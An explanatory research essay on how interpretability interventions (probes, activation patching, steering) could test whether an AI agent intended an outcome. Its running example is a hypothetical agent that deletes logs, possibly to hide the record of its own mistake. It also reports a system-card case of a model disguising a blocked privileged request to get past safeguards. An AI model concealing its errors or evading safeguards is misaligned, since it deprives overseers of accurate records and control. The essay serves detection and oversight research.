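# Testing whether an AI model intended an outcome by changing its internal prediction of that outcome

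## What the test asks and the tools it uses

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network turns an input into an output internally. Researchers mostly use it to find out how a model does something, but they can also use it to investigate what the model was trying to achieve. Most actions have several effects, and a model may represent some of them internally before it acts. One proposed test changes the model's internal prediction of a single effect and checks whether the action changes too. The effect was probably part of the reason for the action if the model drops the action once the prediction is removed, and probably wasn't if the model acts as before.

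In a hypothetical case, a company runs a language model as an agent, meaning that the model issues commands on a computer, reads the results and continues for many steps with little supervision. A nightly job has failed because the disk is full, and the agent has instructions to restart it. Some days earlier, the same agent overwrote a file it should have left alone, and one of the old logs records the command. The agent reads that log while looking for the cause of the failure, then deletes the old logs. This frees disk space, so the job restarts, and it also erases the record of the mistake. The agent could have freed just as much space by deleting a cache on the same disk instead.

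Erasing the record may have been an intended outcome, meaning part of the reason the agent chose this deletion. Or it may have been a side effect. The agent might have picked the logs because people with full disks often delete old logs and its training text is full of that advice, in which case losing the record played no part in the choice, even if the agent foresaw it. The erasure could also be a correlate, something that usually accompanies the real aim and that an observer can mistake for it. Suppose the restart script won't run while any log contains an error line. An agent that wants to remove error lines will then destroy records of its own mistakes nearly every time, and an auditor who counts the cases will find a pattern that looks just like concealment.

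The engineers' next step depends on the answer. If the erasure was a side effect, the agent made an error of competence by putting too little value on logs, and a retention rule or a clearer instruction may be enough. If the agent deleted the logs in order to erase the record, the problem is its goal, which a rule protecting one directory would leave in place. The agent could next hide a mistake in a status report or a commit message. Its good track record elsewhere would also count for less, since an agent that removes evidence of its mistakes will tend to have a good track record.

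Watching the agent more closely is of limited help. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, gives the example of an agent that turns left at a junction. It may have considered both routes, repeated a stored response or followed a local rule, and the turn looks the same in each case. An auditor can rerun the log case with the record moved elsewhere, and should, because such tests take little effort. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, points out that a model may recognise a test and adjust its behaviour, and that two models can produce the same outputs from the same inputs through very different computations.

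### Three causal structures behind the same action

Suppose researchers look inside the agent and find, just before the delete command, a representation that deleting the logs will erase the record. This is a predicted consequence, meaning something the model internally represents as following from an action, whether or not it writes it down. At least three causal structures would produce this representation.

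The prediction that the record will disappear may cause the agent to choose the logs instead of the cache.

A single cue may instead produce both the action and the prediction. For example, the agent may read a directory listing that contains the word "logs". The word triggers a learned habit of deleting logs when a disk is full, and it also makes the agent recall what it has read about their contents. The agent's prediction is correct, but it doesn't cause the deletion.

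Or the agent may first decide to delete the logs, for whatever reason, and then predict what will follow, as a driver who has already chosen a road may think about the bridge ahead.

| Structure | Causal arrows | Effect of changing only the prediction | Effect of changing only the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction drives action | prediction → decision → action | The action can change | The earlier prediction stays |
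| One cue produces both | cue → prediction; cue → decision → action | The action stays | The prediction stays |
| Decision comes first | decision → action; decision → prediction | The action stays | The prediction changes |

The prediction and the action occur together in every row, so finding the prediction doesn't show which row applies. If P is the prediction and A is the action, all three structures allow p(A | P) to differ from p(A), meaning that knowing the prediction can help someone guess the action. To tell whether the prediction drives the action, an experimenter has to set the prediction from outside, which is written do(P) in causal inference. If the prediction does drive the action, p(A | do(P)) depends on the value the experimenter sets. In the other two structures, no arrow runs from P to A, so p(A | do(P)) equals p(A) for every value.

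Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make the same point about refusal. An activation that predicts whether a model will refuse a request may cause the refusal, or an earlier layer may encode another concept that affects both the activation and the refusal. Observational data fit either explanation, but an intervention can distinguish them. The same problem arises outside language models. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof that, for almost all causal models of a standard kind, observational data do not determine what an intervention would do. It also describes the interventionist account of causation, on which a causal claim is a claim about what happens under interventions. The test applies that account to the causal link from a predicted consequence to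 an action.

An intervention might settle the matter, but it can also mislead. The experimenter has to change the prediction without editing the cue or the decision. If the edit also blurs the agent's representation of the log directory as a whole, the agent may turn to the cache for a reason unrelated to its mistake. An unchanged action is ambiguous too, since the model may hold a second copy of the prediction that the edit missed. Real models can mix the structures. An agent may lean towards the logs out of habit, then work out the consequence and proceed or stop because of it, so the prediction still affects the action even though the decision came early.

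The question about the logs is also about a single occasion, because it asks whether the agent would have deleted them that night if it had not expected the record to disappear. Joshi and colleagues place such questions at the top of a ladder of causal claims, above associations and the average effects of interventions, and consider most of them unverifiable without controlled supervision. But an experimenter can rerun a network on the same input with one internal change, which nobody can do with a person. The result holds for that run and is only weak evidence about other inputs.

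### Reading what a model represents

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, often thousands long. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feedforward network, which transforms the numbers at each token separately. Activations are the numbers the model computes at a given layer and token position. Recording them shows what state the model was in, but not what that state represents or what effect it has.

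Layers mostly add to what is already there. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, in terms of a residual stream: a running sum at each token position that every component reads from and adds to. Leaving out some rescaling, the rule for one layer is

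new stream = old stream + attention output + feedforward output.

If layer 10 writes something about the contents of the old logs into the stream, layer 30 can still read it, and an experimenter who adds numbers to the stream at layer 10 changes the input to every later layer. Measurements along the stream can show by which layer and token a piece of information has become available to the rest of the computation. They don't show the order in which the model thinks and decides because, as Sion notes, layers are successive transformations and not moments in time, and a measurement taken before the output may still come after the model has committed to a decision.

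Researchers train probes to find out what the numbers represent. A probe is a small classifier that reads a specified piece of information from activations, usually by taking a weighted sum of them. For the log case, a researcher would collect many episodes with full disks, label each one by whether the deletion would destroy a record of the agent's mistake, and fit the weights to the labels. If the probe also does well on new episodes, this shows that the information is present in a readable form, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues mention that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later part of the model uses. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), Elazar and colleagues concluded in 2021 that the accuracy of ordinary probes does not correlate with how much a property matters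 to the task.

Experiments on a network that plays the board game Othello provide both kinds of evidence. The network learned from sequences of moves, without being given the board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes how researchers first trained probes that recovered the position of the pieces from the network's activations. They then edited the activations, and its predicted moves shifted to ones that would be legal on the altered board. The edits showed that the predicted moves depended on the internal board, which the probes alone had not shown.

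The second step can fail even when the first succeeds. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models in which probes could read spatial information at a central layer. Editing along a single direction had a selective effect of 33.2 percentage points in Chameleon-7B. In BAGEL, the effect was −7.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Removing sixteen directions at once did change BAGEL's behaviour, but not selectively, and the paper concludes that the information was entangled with the model's general capacity. In the log case, a failed edit might therefore mean either that the model did not use the prediction or that nobody managed to isolate it.

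Developers already draw conclusions about intent-like states from readings of this kind. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic published the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a report on the behaviour and risks of a new model. In one episode, safeguards blocked an earlier version of the model from launching a process with elevated permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then tried to get around it by disguising the request. Anthropic found that internal features associated with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active during such episodes, and took this to mean that the model was aware of acting deceptively. That inference is reasonable, but the features don't show whether concealment was the point of the action, because they could be active under any of the three structures. A blocked command is a strong cue for thoughts about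 evasion, and a model that has already chosen to disguise a request will very likely represent the disguise.

### Changing what a model represents

Activation patching replaces activations in one run of a model (the recipient run) with activations from another (the donor run). In the log case, the recipient would be the original episode, and the donor would be an identical episode except that the old logs contain no trace of the mistake. The experimenter copies the activations that carry the prediction from the donor into the recipient, lets the run continue, and checks whether the agent still prefers the logs to the cache. Patching can show that the activations at a particular place in the network affect the action on the inputs tested.

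Steering needs no donor run during the test. The experimenter finds a direction in the activations, often by subtracting the average activation in one class of examples from the average in another, and adds a multiple of it to the residual stream. A direction that separates "the record will be gone" from "the record will survive" would let the experimenter gradually strengthen or weaken the prediction. If behaviour changes reliably with the multiple, something along that direction influences behaviour. It is less certain what that something is, since steering can affect several features at once or produce the expected behaviour by an unintended route, as Barez and colleagues caution. Patching has the same weakness whenever the copied activations carry more than the prediction.

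### Why the model's own account is not enough

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, a practice known as chain of thought. This text shows which considerations the model put into words, and it can influence the tokens that follow. But it may not reveal the model's intention, because it may leave out what settled the choice or be written after the choice was settled. For example, the agent in the log case might correctly write that old logs are safe to delete and that the job needs the space, even if something else settled its choice.

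The last possibility is well documented. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied two reasoning models that had to choose whether to call a software tool. A probe could predict the choice before the model had written any reasoning. It scored above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Steering along the direction of the decision then reversed between 7 and 79 percent of choices, depending on the model and benchmark, while steering along a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. The written reasoning often changed to fit the new choice. For example, one model was asked to play a song when its only available tool set the volume. Without steering it correctly declined, but with steering it wrote reasoning that led it to set the volume to 100.

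Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found much the same in five other models on questions with two possible answers. Steering towards a wrong answer made some of the models invent facts to support it, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. The exception was logical deduction, where probes taken before the reasoning did clearly worse, scoring between 0.69 and 0.88. Written reasoning also improved accuracy most on this task, so the models were apparently still working out the answer as they wrote.

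Even on tasks where a model could decide before reasoning, it doesn't always do so. *Why2Speak* (2026) examines models that choose whether to intervene or abstain. When the model answered directly, a probe could read the choice from its activations almost perfectly before any explanation appeared. When a model trained to reason worked through the case first, its activations predicted the choice barely better than the text alone until near the end, when the score rose to 0.976. The order of deciding and reasoning therefore needs to be measured for each model and task.

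None of these experiments shows what outcome a choice was meant to achieve. Esakkiraja and colleagues and Cox and colleagues steered the decision or the answer itself, so it is not very surprising that the output changed. In the log case, an experimenter would have to avoid steering the decision directly and change only the agent's expectation that the record will disappear, while the agent still expects either deletion to free the space.

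## When an outcome counts as intended

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes intending to do something in the future, doing something intentionally, and the intention with which someone acts, as when a person types in order to finish a letter. The log case is about the third. The agent plainly chose to delete the logs, and an auditor wants to know what the deletion was for.

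An agent that foresaw the erasure and went ahead may still not have intended it. Peet (2023), in *Contrastive Intentions*, describes Ben, whom a billionaire pays three million dollars to pump poisonous gas into a house. Ben discovers that a family is inside. He doesn't want to kill anyone, but he wants the money, so he keeps pumping and the family dies. Most people will say that Ben killed the family intentionally, yet deny that he intended to kill them. Peet supports the denial with three marks of intention from the philosopher Michael Bratman, all of which are missing here. Ben doesn't look for a way to make sure the family dies, he would be free to take an option that spared them, and he makes no effort towards their deaths as such.

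Criminal law often punishes people for side effects they foresaw as well as for outcomes they wanted. English juries may find the intention needed for murder if death was a virtual certainty and the defendant knew it, which lawyers call oblique intent. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, discusses the standard example of a plane owner who bombs his own aircraft for the insurance. Ashton counts a side effect as obliquely intended if it is likely enough in the cases where the plan succeeds. The passengers' deaths therefore count even if the bomb has only a 1.5 percent chance of exploding, because they die whenever the insurer pays. This test doesn't depend on whether the owner wanted them to die, and Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) suggests that courts should find oblique intent easier to establish in an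 algorithm for that reason. Oblique intent doesn't help with the log case, because the engineers need to know what the agent wanted before they can fix it.

Ordinary judgement is also a poor guide to what somebody intended. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, experiments by Joshua Knobe found that people more readily call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. An auditor who thinks erasing evidence is sinister may judge it intentional for that reason alone, so a definition that can be calculated is useful.

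### Guaranteeing the outcome

All the effects of an action occur together, so it is hard to tell which of them the action was meant to produce. Compagno (2024), in *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, calls this the fundamental problem of inferring purposes. For example, people who train for a sport lose weight, get fit, live longer and win medals. Compagno proposes interfering with one effect, such as by barring some athletes from competitions. If they train as much as before, winning medals was not among their reasons for training. The experimenter cuts the link between the action and the outcome, so that the action no longer produces it, and watches whether the action continues.

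In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) consider the opposite change, which is to guarantee the outcome. By their definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent had it been guaranteed to cause that outcome too. For example, Alice waters her plants so that they will grow, and she would have no reason to water them if they were sure to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the payment but not to destroy the car, because he would still want the fire if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, but not if he were sure to be paid.

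The definition also covers outcomes that an agent wants only as a means to something else. A robot fetching coffee must first get beans and use the espresso machine. It would skip either step if somebody else had already done it, so both count as intended.

Many actions have more than one reason, so guaranteeing one outcome may not change what the agent does. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, imagine a man, Louis, who plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch. Each death gives him 50 units of utility, a measure of how much an agent values a result, so the bomb is worth 100 to him, leaving aside the risk of jail. If Rufus were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth only 50, so Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella. He would also plant it to kill Rufus if Sibella were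 going to die anyway. Neither death therefore seems intended when each is tested separately.

Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the alternative as good as the chosen action. Both deaths must be guaranteed to raise the value of doing nothing to 100, so Louis intended both. If he gained 100 from Rufus's death and nothing from Sibella's, guaranteeing Rufus's death would be enough, and Sibella's would be a side effect.

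The last refinement excludes outcomes that happen by luck. Suppose a spy sends false signals to lure submarines into a minefield. If a signal never arrives and the submarine enters the minefield after picking a direction at random, the spy got the wanted result without causing it. Ward and colleagues use the term "setting" for each way the facts outside the agent's control could turn out, and they keep only the smallest set of settings in which guaranteeing the outcome is needed. For example, suppose a cleanup script wipes the old logs on some nights whatever the agent does. Guaranteeing the erasure on those nights makes no difference to the comparison, so the agent doesn't intentionally cause it then, even if it does on every other night.

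### The inequality

Let π be the agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing an action from what it observes, and let π̂ be an alternative policy. U is the agent's total utility, E is the average over settings weighted by how probable the agent thinks they are, Y is a set of outcomes and W is the set of settings in which the experimenter guarantees them. The central condition is

E(U under π) ≤ E(U under π̂, with Y held in W at the values it would have under π).

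The left side is the utility the agent expects from what it actually does. The right side is the utility it would expect from the alternative if the outcomes in Y still turned out as they do under π. When the right side is at least as large, π is no longer better than the alternative, so the agent must have preferred π for the sake of Y. The agent intended every outcome in Y, in the settings in W, if no smaller Y or W also satisfies the inequality.

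Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had already used nearly the same inequality to define when an agent intends to affect a variable, such as whether a patient lives. This doesn't specify which value of the variable the agent intended. A surgeon whose patient dies meant to affect whether the patient lived, but didn't intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore added that the intended value must be the best one the agent considers possible. This works for the surgeon but is too strict in other cases, since an agent may act for a result that is merely good enough. They also noted that it is odd to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the top prize.

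Ward and colleagues found a worse problem with the best-outcome rule. Suppose a recommendation algorithm shows addictive videos to keep people watching. Occasionally a user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the algorithm its highest score, although it can't make anyone fall asleep. Under the rule, the algorithm intends the viewing time of sleeping users but not the viewing time that its videos produce. Replacing the rule with minimal settings reverses both conclusions. Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if, in its own model of the world, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome.

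### Three versions of the log case

Suppose the agent assigns a utility of 10 to freeing the disk space and a utility of w to erasing the record, where w may be positive, zero or negative. Each deletion also has a penalty for drawbacks such as the time it takes or the trouble of rebuilding files later. Deleting the logs is worth 10 + w minus its penalty, while deleting the cache is worth 10 minus its penalty, because the record survives.

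In case A the agent wants the record gone, and w is 3. The penalty is 2 for deleting the logs and 1 for deleting the cache. Deleting the logs scores 11 and deleting the cache scores 9, so the agent deletes the logs. If the record were going to disappear either way, deleting the cache would score 12 and become the better choice, so the agent intended the record's erasure.

In case B the agent doesn't care about the record, so w is 0, and deleting the logs takes less effort than deleting the cache (1 compared with 2). The logs score 9 and the cache scores 8. Guaranteeing the erasure changes neither score. The agent chose the logs because they took less effort to delete, and losing the record was a side effect.

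Case C is like case B, except that the agent slightly prefers to keep the record (w = −0.5). It still deletes the logs, because that option scores 8.5 and the cache option scores 8. Guaranteeing the erasure would lower the cache option's score to 7.5. The erasure is a side effect the agent tolerates, like the deaths in Ben's case.

| Case | Scores as things stand (logs, cache) | Erasure guaranteed (logs, cache) | Link cut (logs, cache) | Status of the erasure |
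|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: w = 3 | 11, 9 | 11, 12 | 8, 9 | Intended |
| B: w = 0 | 9, 8 | 9, 8 | 9, 8 | Side effect the agent is indifferent to |
| C: w = −0.5 | 8.5, 8 | 8.5, 7.5 | 9, 8 | Side effect the agent tolerates |

Once the link is cut, deleting the logs no longer erases the record, perhaps because a backup exists. The agent in case A switches to the cache. In case B it still deletes the logs, exactly as before. In case C it also still deletes them, and has more to gain because the only drawback is gone.

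The agent in case C also responds to what it predicts. If it learned that the logs held a far more important record, and w fell to −2, the logs would score 7 against 8 for the cache, and it would leave the logs alone. An experimenter who made the expected loss four times larger would see this agent stop. The same change in case A would raise w from 3 to 12 and the score for the logs from 11 to 20, so the agent that wanted the record gone would carry on. Anyone who treated every change of behaviour as a sign of intention would therefore wrongly conclude that the agent in case C intended the loss and the agent in case A did not. The test has to consider which way the prediction was changed, because an agent drops an action when it stops expecting an outcome that it intended, but also when it starts expecting a greater loss than it will tolerate.

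The size of an edit also matters. Let p be the agent's estimate of the probability that deleting the logs will erase the record. In case A the logs score 8 + 3p and the cache scores 9, so the agent switches to the cache only when p falls below one third. An edit that lowered p from 1 to 0.5 would leave the agent's action unchanged, even though the agent intended the erasure. In case C the logs score 9 − 0.5p, which stays above 8 for every p.

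In these three cases, guaranteeing the erasure and cutting the link must give the same answer, because utility is a simple sum and 11 ≤ 9 + 3 is the same inequality as 11 − 3 ≤ 9. The two tests can give different answers when one outcome can substitute for another. Suppose an agent needs only one of two outcomes, and a single action produces both. Guaranteeing one outcome makes the action pointless, but if the action's link to that outcome is cut instead, the action is still worth taking because it produces the other.

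### The comparison and the list of outcomes

So far the comparison has been with deleting the cache, but a different alternative can change which outcomes count as intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner make the set of alternatives an explicit part of their definition. In one of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If his alternative was having no job, he intended both to earn the money and to impress her. If his alternative was a job with the same pay that would have pleased his parents instead, he intended only to impress her, because he would have had the money either way. Peet argues that intentions themselves are relative to an alternative. Ben intends to kill the family rather than stop pumping, but he doesn't intend to kill them rather than let them live.

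A poorly chosen alternative can make an intended outcome look like a side effect. In case A with w reduced to 1.5, deleting the logs scores 9.5 and deleting the cache scores 9. If the alternative is doing nothing, guaranteeing the free space gives it a score of 10, which is enough by itself to beat 9.5, so the erasure looks like a side effect. If the alternative is deleting the cache, guaranteeing the erasure raises its score from 9 to 10.5, which shows that the erasure is intended. Deleting the cache is the better comparison for the auditor because it provides the legitimate benefit, free space, without the suspicious one, the erasure.

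Whether an outcome counts as intended also depends on which outcomes the experimenter lists separately. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop, where it will hit one man and stop. The person who diverts it intends the hit but not the death if "the trolley hits the man" and "the man dies" are separate variables, but intends the death too if a single variable covers both. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no clear resolution of it.

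The same problem arises in the log case, where the agent deletes the log files to free space. An experimenter who treats "the files are gone" and "the record is gone" as one outcome, and compares deletion with doing nothing, will wrongly conclude that even the indifferent agent in case B intended to erase the record. A backup can separate the two outcomes, because the record then survives when the files are deleted. A case in which the outcomes actually occur separately is better evidence than a diagram that only labels them separately.

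### Reading intention from behaviour

Nobody can look up w for a real model, so Ward and colleagues give a second definition that doesn't mention utility. Under this definition, an agent behaviourally intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would change the agent's policy. The same requirements for the smallest sets of outcomes and settings apply. They use this definition to interpret earlier experiments on agents in the video game CoinRun and their own conversations with a language model.

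The two definitions agree under two assumptions. First, the agent is robustly optimal, meaning it picks a policy with the highest expected utility under every intervention an experimenter might make. Second, it prefers its original policy to the alternative only when the original is strictly better.

To prove this, first suppose the agent switches from π to π̂ when the experimenter guarantees Y, but the inequality fails, so that π is worth more than π̂ even with Y guaranteed. Guaranteeing Y doesn't change the value of π, since π would have produced Y anyway. The agent has therefore switched to something worse, which an optimal agent never does. Conversely, suppose the inequality holds. If π̂ is now strictly better, an optimal agent must switch, and if the two are tied, the second assumption makes it switch.

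The theorem explains why guaranteeing an outcome doesn't make a tolerated side effect count as an aim. In case C, the guarantee lowers the score for the cache, so an optimal agent still chooses the logs. A real model, however, may change its action because the intervention distracted it or reminded it of a rule, and the behavioural definition would count that as intention too.

### What happened with GPT-4

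Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural definition on GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model that later models have far surpassed. They wrote a prompt, added a sentence that guaranteed some outcome, and checked whether the meaning of the reply changed. They reported individual exchanges rather than measured rates.

In the clearest example, the prompt instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, the model hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user suggested a banana unprompted, it agreed, but when the user suggested an apple, it kept hinting. The model therefore intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple". In another version, the prompt stated that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first tried to get the user to say "monkey" and moved on once they had, as the definition predicts when one outcome is a means to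 another.

A medical example is harder to interpret. A user who might be having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 replied that the user should call the emergency number and not attempt self-treatment. When told that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin, with a warning about allergies. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that the model intended the user to seek medical help. But the model could also have learned from medical texts to give different replies depending on whether someone has already called for help, without predicting what the user would do next.

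In the most instructive example, the behavioural definition gave the wrong answer. A user asked GPT-4 to translate a French text containing instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, and it did. Ward and colleagues then added a sentence in which the user claimed to know already how to make C-4. This guaranteed the outcome "the user knows how to make C-4", and GPT-4 refused to translate the text. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives.

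Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the added sentence named it, in which case the sentence changed what the model believed it was doing. Or it may have recognised the instructions from the start, and naming C-4 shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. They accept that, on the second explanation, GPT-4 may have intended to teach the user. But the wording of the refusal doesn't support that. GPT-4 said it couldn't help, which is how a model responds to a dangerous request, but a strange response to finding that the user no longer needs the answer.

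Either way, the added sentence both guaranteed an outcome and changed how the model read the request. A control prompt that mentioned C-4 without claiming that the user knew how to make it would show whether the name alone caused the refusal, but not whether the name had changed the model's beliefs or its priorities. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the general problem. Observers can usually assume that an animal has drives such as feeding and fleeing, and work out its beliefs from its behaviour. But a language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, and many combinations of them fit the same behaviour.

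### Why change the prediction inside the model

The same problem would arise in the log case. An experimenter could tell the agent that a script will wipe the old logs at midnight. This guarantees the erasure, but it also guarantees the free space, so the agent may do nothing. The experimenter could instead say that someone has already removed the error records from the logs. But that draws attention to the records, hints that somebody cares about them, and may make the agent suspect a test. The agent might also disbelieve the claim.

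Changing the stated facts indirectly changes what the agent expects. The original definition concerns that expectation, because its inequality refers to the agent's own model of the world. Ward and colleagues used behaviour because such models are difficult to examine in real systems, and they had to assume that the observer's causal model matched the agent's. The C-4 example shows what can happen when the two models differ.

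Editing the activations could change the agent's prediction without changing the prompt. If an experimenter removes the prediction that deleting the logs will erase the record, the agent no longer connects the two, though the real logs and record are unchanged. If the experimenter instead adds the prediction that deleting the cache will also erase the record, the agent expects the record to be erased whichever one it deletes. Either edit should make the agent switch to deleting the cache in case A, but not in cases B or C. This method replaces the assumption about a shared causal model with the assumption that the edited activations carry the prediction and nothing else that affects the choice, which an experimenter can at least check with further measurements.

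### Does a thermostat have intentions?

Ward and colleagues concede that the behavioural definition may ascribe intent to any system that adapts under intervention. A thermostat switches a heater on when a room is cold, but leaves it off if sunshine keeps the room warm. When Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4, they counted a different output as a different policy. By that standard, the thermostat intended to warm the room.

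The reply that the thermostat's policy never changed would apply equally to GPT-4. The thermostat follows the rule "heat when cold" throughout, and the sunshine only alters its input. A language model with fixed weights also applies one unchanging rule to whatever prompt it receives. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) accept a similar consequence in *Discovering Agents*, which defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. Under that definition, a policy learned by trial and error is generally not an agent once training has ended, although the training process that produced it is.

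Their thermostat example suggests a better reply. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat will keep switching it on in the cold, making the room colder still. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent, but the thermostat alone doesn't. The thermostat would also keep signalling for heat if the heater were disconnected, because it responds to the present temperature and doesn't predict what heating will do.

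The internal test has an advantage over the behavioural definition here, because it requires a predicted consequence that can be changed, and the thermostat doesn't have one. The objection still applies to very small networks, in which an experimenter might label a single number "the prediction" because it happens to correlate with what follows. If changing that number changes the action, the network passes, and it may seem generous to call the result an intention. One could treat intention as a matter of degree. MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score a system by how well the hypothesis that it is pursuing a given goal predicts its behaviour. A mouse that wanders at random through a maze scores lowest for seeking cheese, and one that always takes the single best route scores highest. Such a score separates weak cases from strong ones, but it measures how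 well behaviour fits a goal, and a system's behaviour can fit a goal well even if the system doesn't represent that goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their examples are no problem for Ward and colleagues' definition. In one, a mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns, so random movement looks like perfect pursuit of the black hole. The mouse can't influence that outcome, so Ward and colleagues wouldn't count it as intended.

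Their point about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat, and one can always describe the goal more finely. Likewise, the agent that deletes the logs may intend to erase the record of its own mistake, every record of any mistake, or every line that contains the word "error". No experiment can rule out every description, but an engineer who suspects concealment only needs to distinguish a few. The engineer can test cases where one outcome occurs without the others, such as a log that records the mistake without using the word "error".

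## Choosing which consequence to change

An agent can intend an outcome only if it expects its action to produce that outcome and gains something when the outcome happens. Ward and colleagues' causal diagrams show these conditions as two arrows, one from the decision to the outcome and one from the outcome to the agent's utility. An experimenter can therefore test for intention by breaking either arrow. In the log case, breaking the first means the agent no longer expects deleting the logs to erase the record of its mistake. Breaking the second means it still expects the record to disappear but gains nothing from that.

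Psychologists have been disrupting these two links in animals for decades to find out whether a hungry rat presses a lever to get food or simply because the lever is in front of it. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* (Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre, 2013) describes goal-directed behaviour as depending on two things the animal has learned: which action produces which outcome, and what that outcome is currently worth. A habit needs neither, because it connects a stimulus, such as the sight of the lever, directly to a response. An agent that deletes logs whenever a disk is full acts on something like a habit.

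### Making the outcome worthless

Outcome devaluation breaks the second arrow. *Investigating habits* (Smith and Graybiel, 2014) describes an early experiment in which rats learned to press a lever for food. The experimenter then paired the food with lithium chloride, a drug that causes nausea, until the rats developed an aversion to the food. Finally, the experimenter returned the rats to the lever, which no longer delivered anything, and measured how much they pressed it.

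The middle stage takes place away from the lever, so no rat ever presses and then feels sick. A rat can press less in the final stage only by combining two separate lessons, that the lever produces this food and that this food is now unpleasant. Moderately trained rats did press less, which suggests that they had been pressing for the food. Rats trained long after they had mastered the task kept pressing, which psychologists treat as the mark of a habit. Habits also form with less training if food becomes available only at varying intervals, which weakens the connection between pressing and reward.

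The final stage has to take place without food. Otherwise a rat that pressed out of habit would get the unpleasant food after each press and soon learn to stop, and the experimenter would mistake this new learning for evidence of a goal. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with an aversion to sucrose pellets pressed about as much as rats without one when the levers delivered nothing, but pressed less than them when the levers delivered pellets again. An experimenter who ran only the test with pellets would have wrongly concluded that the rats were pressing to get them.

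A language-model agent can also learn from what happens after it acts. If an experimenter edits the agent's prediction and then lets it issue twenty commands, the output of an early one, such as a directory listing, may bring back the old prediction or contradict the new one, which will affect later commands. The experimenter should therefore score the agent's first choice after the edit, before the agent has read any results.

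A rat may also press less because it is ill or has lost interest in food. Experimenters can rule this out by training two actions that produce different foods and devaluing only one food. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats ate their fill of one of two foods, then had five minutes with both levers but no food. They pressed less on the lever for the food they had just eaten than on the other lever. A general loss of appetite would have reduced pressing on both. In the log case, deleting the cache corresponds to pressing the second lever. After an edit, an agent that switches to the cache is still trying to clear the disk, but an agent that stops working on the disk may be confused.

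### Breaking the link between action and outcome

Contingency degradation breaks the first arrow. As before, a rat learns to press a lever for food, but the experimenter then delivers the same food whether or not the rat presses. A rat that presses to get food now has less reason to press, so it presses less, even though the food hasn't become unpleasant.

Free food also fills the animal up, which could reduce pressing by itself. The primate experiment in *Controlling one's world* controlled for this with a comparison session in which the free juice differed from the juice the animals were working for. The free juice was filling in both sessions, but it made the response pointless only when the two juices were the same.

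Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, express the strength of the link as

ΔP = p(outcome | action) − p(outcome | no action).

In their training phase, pressing a key produced coins with probability 0.6 and not pressing never did, so ΔP was 0.6. In the test phase, pressing still produced coins with probability 0.6, but not pressing produced them with probability 0.9, so ΔP was −0.3 and people earned more by not pressing.

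The formula also covers the two changes that define an intended outcome. Guaranteeing the outcome raises the second probability to 1, while cutting the link between the action and the outcome lowers the first until the action makes no difference. Both are extreme forms of contingency degradation. An animal has to learn the new probabilities from experience, but an experimenter can try to write them directly into a model's activations.

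### Why change the prediction and not the value?

With a model, an experimenter could in principle edit either the prediction or the value. For a simple choice between the logs and the cache, the two edits should have the same effect. In case A, the agent wants the record gone, so the erasure adds 3 points to the score for the logs. Either edit removes those points, and the agent switches to the cache.

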